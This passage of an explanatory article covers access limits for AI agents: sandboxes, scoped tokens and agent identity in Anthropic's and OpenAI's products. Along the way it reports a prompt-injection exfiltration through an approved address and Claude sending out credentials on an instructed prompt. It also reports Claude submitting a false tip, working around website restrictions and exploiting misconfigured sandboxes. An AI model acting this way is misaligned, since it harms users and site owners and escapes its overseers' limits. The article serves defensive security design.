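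In an internal exercise in February, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that asked it, among ordinary setup steps, to send out secret credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A defence that checks whether the agent is doing what its user asked could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. Such a check would also miss a bad list of deletions that the owner had approved. Blocking the network connection would have stopped the credentials from being sent, whoever gave the instruction.

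Anthropic agrees that not deploying an agent has a growing downside, but it argues that firm limits allow agents more freedom within them. When it put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't reach anything outside. For coding, this is a strong answer to the objection that hard limits make agents less useful. It is weaker for a mailbox, because the valuable emails are inside the area where the agent has to work.

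#### Different limits for different users

Anthropic varies the limits with how well it expects a user to judge the agent's actions:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What a failure can reach | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | That container | Nothing |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | The working folder | Shell commands |
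| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares | Which folders to share |

Programmers can usually read a shell command, so asking them to approve one makes some sense. Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to work out what a command would delete. Anthropic argues that where an approval needs expertise the user lacks, an administrator should set an absolute limit instead.

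Yue could presumably read the commands on her phone, but most employees couldn't. A company that copied a programming tool's approval screens into its email agent would be asking most of its employees to approve commands they don't understand.

Cowork also lets a user share a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable with deletion blocked. Gmail has no similar scope that would let an agent archive messages but not trash them. Blocking deletion probably doesn't protect files completely, because an agent that can write to a file may be able to erase its contents.

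These limits cover files. Anthropic notes that a compromised agent can reach only the shared folders until the user adds connectors, which link Claude to outside services. A Cowork user who connected an email account with permission to trash messages would also need a limit on that connection, because the virtual machine restricts only what the agent does on the user's computer.

#### What isolation costs

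At first Anthropic ran Cowork's entire agent inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product was unusable and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside it.

Isolation also hides the agent from the company's other defences. Security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't see into Cowork's virtual machine, and the reason was that the isolation containing Claude also kept their software out. Administrators can collect the event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. To catch a deletion in progress, a company would need alerts somewhere else, such as at the mail service.

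One of Anthropic's limits failed in a way that applies directly to email. Cowork allowed connections only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that instructions planted in a file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The network check allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request carries the session's own credential.

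Anthropic now treats every entry on such a list as permission to do anything possible at that address. For mail, approving "Gmail" or "gog" approves every operation the agent's token allows.

Anthropic also found that its standard, widely used isolation software held up while the parts it had built itself failed. This counts against the small home-made program suggested earlier for deleting approved messages, and against most intermediaries. A program that accepts a list of message IDs and does nothing else is short enough to test properly, but Google's own scopes have been tested far more, so an owner who needs only suggestions should prefer those scopes.

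### Whose identity should the agent use?

Both companies treat identity as a separate control. OpenAI keeps Codex's credentials in the computer's protected password store and ties each login to its company workspace. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The agent gets a narrower token for each session, which can be revoked without locking the user out. With a token like that, Yue could have cut off the agent and kept using her mail to repair the damage.

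Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suspects the answer is some of each. An agent that inherits its user's permissions can do anything the user can, which is how Yue's agent could empty her inbox. An agent with its own identity starts with no permissions, and somebody has to grant each one. That takes more administration but makes excessive permissions easier to notice.

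Anthropic refers its readers to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards agency, and to guidance on adopting agents from six national agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre with its American and British counterparts. It also recommends ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. None of these is a law. NIST doesn't regulate private companies, the security agencies are giving advice, and a company can choose whether to follow the ISO standard unless a customer's contract requires it.

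### Claude on other people's websites

Access limits can fail when an agent reaches systems that its operator doesn't control. In a test on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

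Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a wider set of cases, some on US government websites. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and in others it exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the cases much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and told the agencies involved.

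Anthropic also removed live web access from its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The false tip and the bypassed restrictions are different failures. A public tip form has to accept messages from strangers, so the website had no permission to check and no good way to recognise a tip that a model had invented. Gmail can protect an inbox because it issued the access token and can check what the token allows. When a service is open to everybody, the limit has to be on the agent's side, and nothing on that side stopped the false tip.

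The workarounds are more troubling for the argument here, because restrictions were in place. Some were meant to keep data behind a token or a fee, which seems similar to the protection a Gmail scope provides. But a restriction works only if the software checks every route to the data, and small websites often leave some routes unchecked. Gmail's checks have faced many more attempts to bypass them, which is a good reason to rely on a read-only token for Gmail, but not a reason to assume that any system with a login is equally safe.

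Anthropic's blunt response, disconnecting its tests from the live web, makes sense because nobody can find the gaps in every website an agent might visit. But tests without the live web are less like real use, and a business whose agents book travel or place orders can't disconnect those agents at all. Stored pages, which OpenAI uses for Codex, are a reasonable compromise for agents that only need to read.

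Disconnection also has to work as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a search of records from the company's recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no model that had broken out to reach something off limits. It did find several sandboxes that people had misconfigured, and models had used those mistakes, though without compromising any outside system.

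Anthropic had by then added a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its surroundings or unexpectedly gets internet access. If it detects either, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company with an email agent can run an easier check before the agent's first real job. It can use the agent's exact credential to try to trash a worthless message, and confirm that Gmail blocks the attempt.
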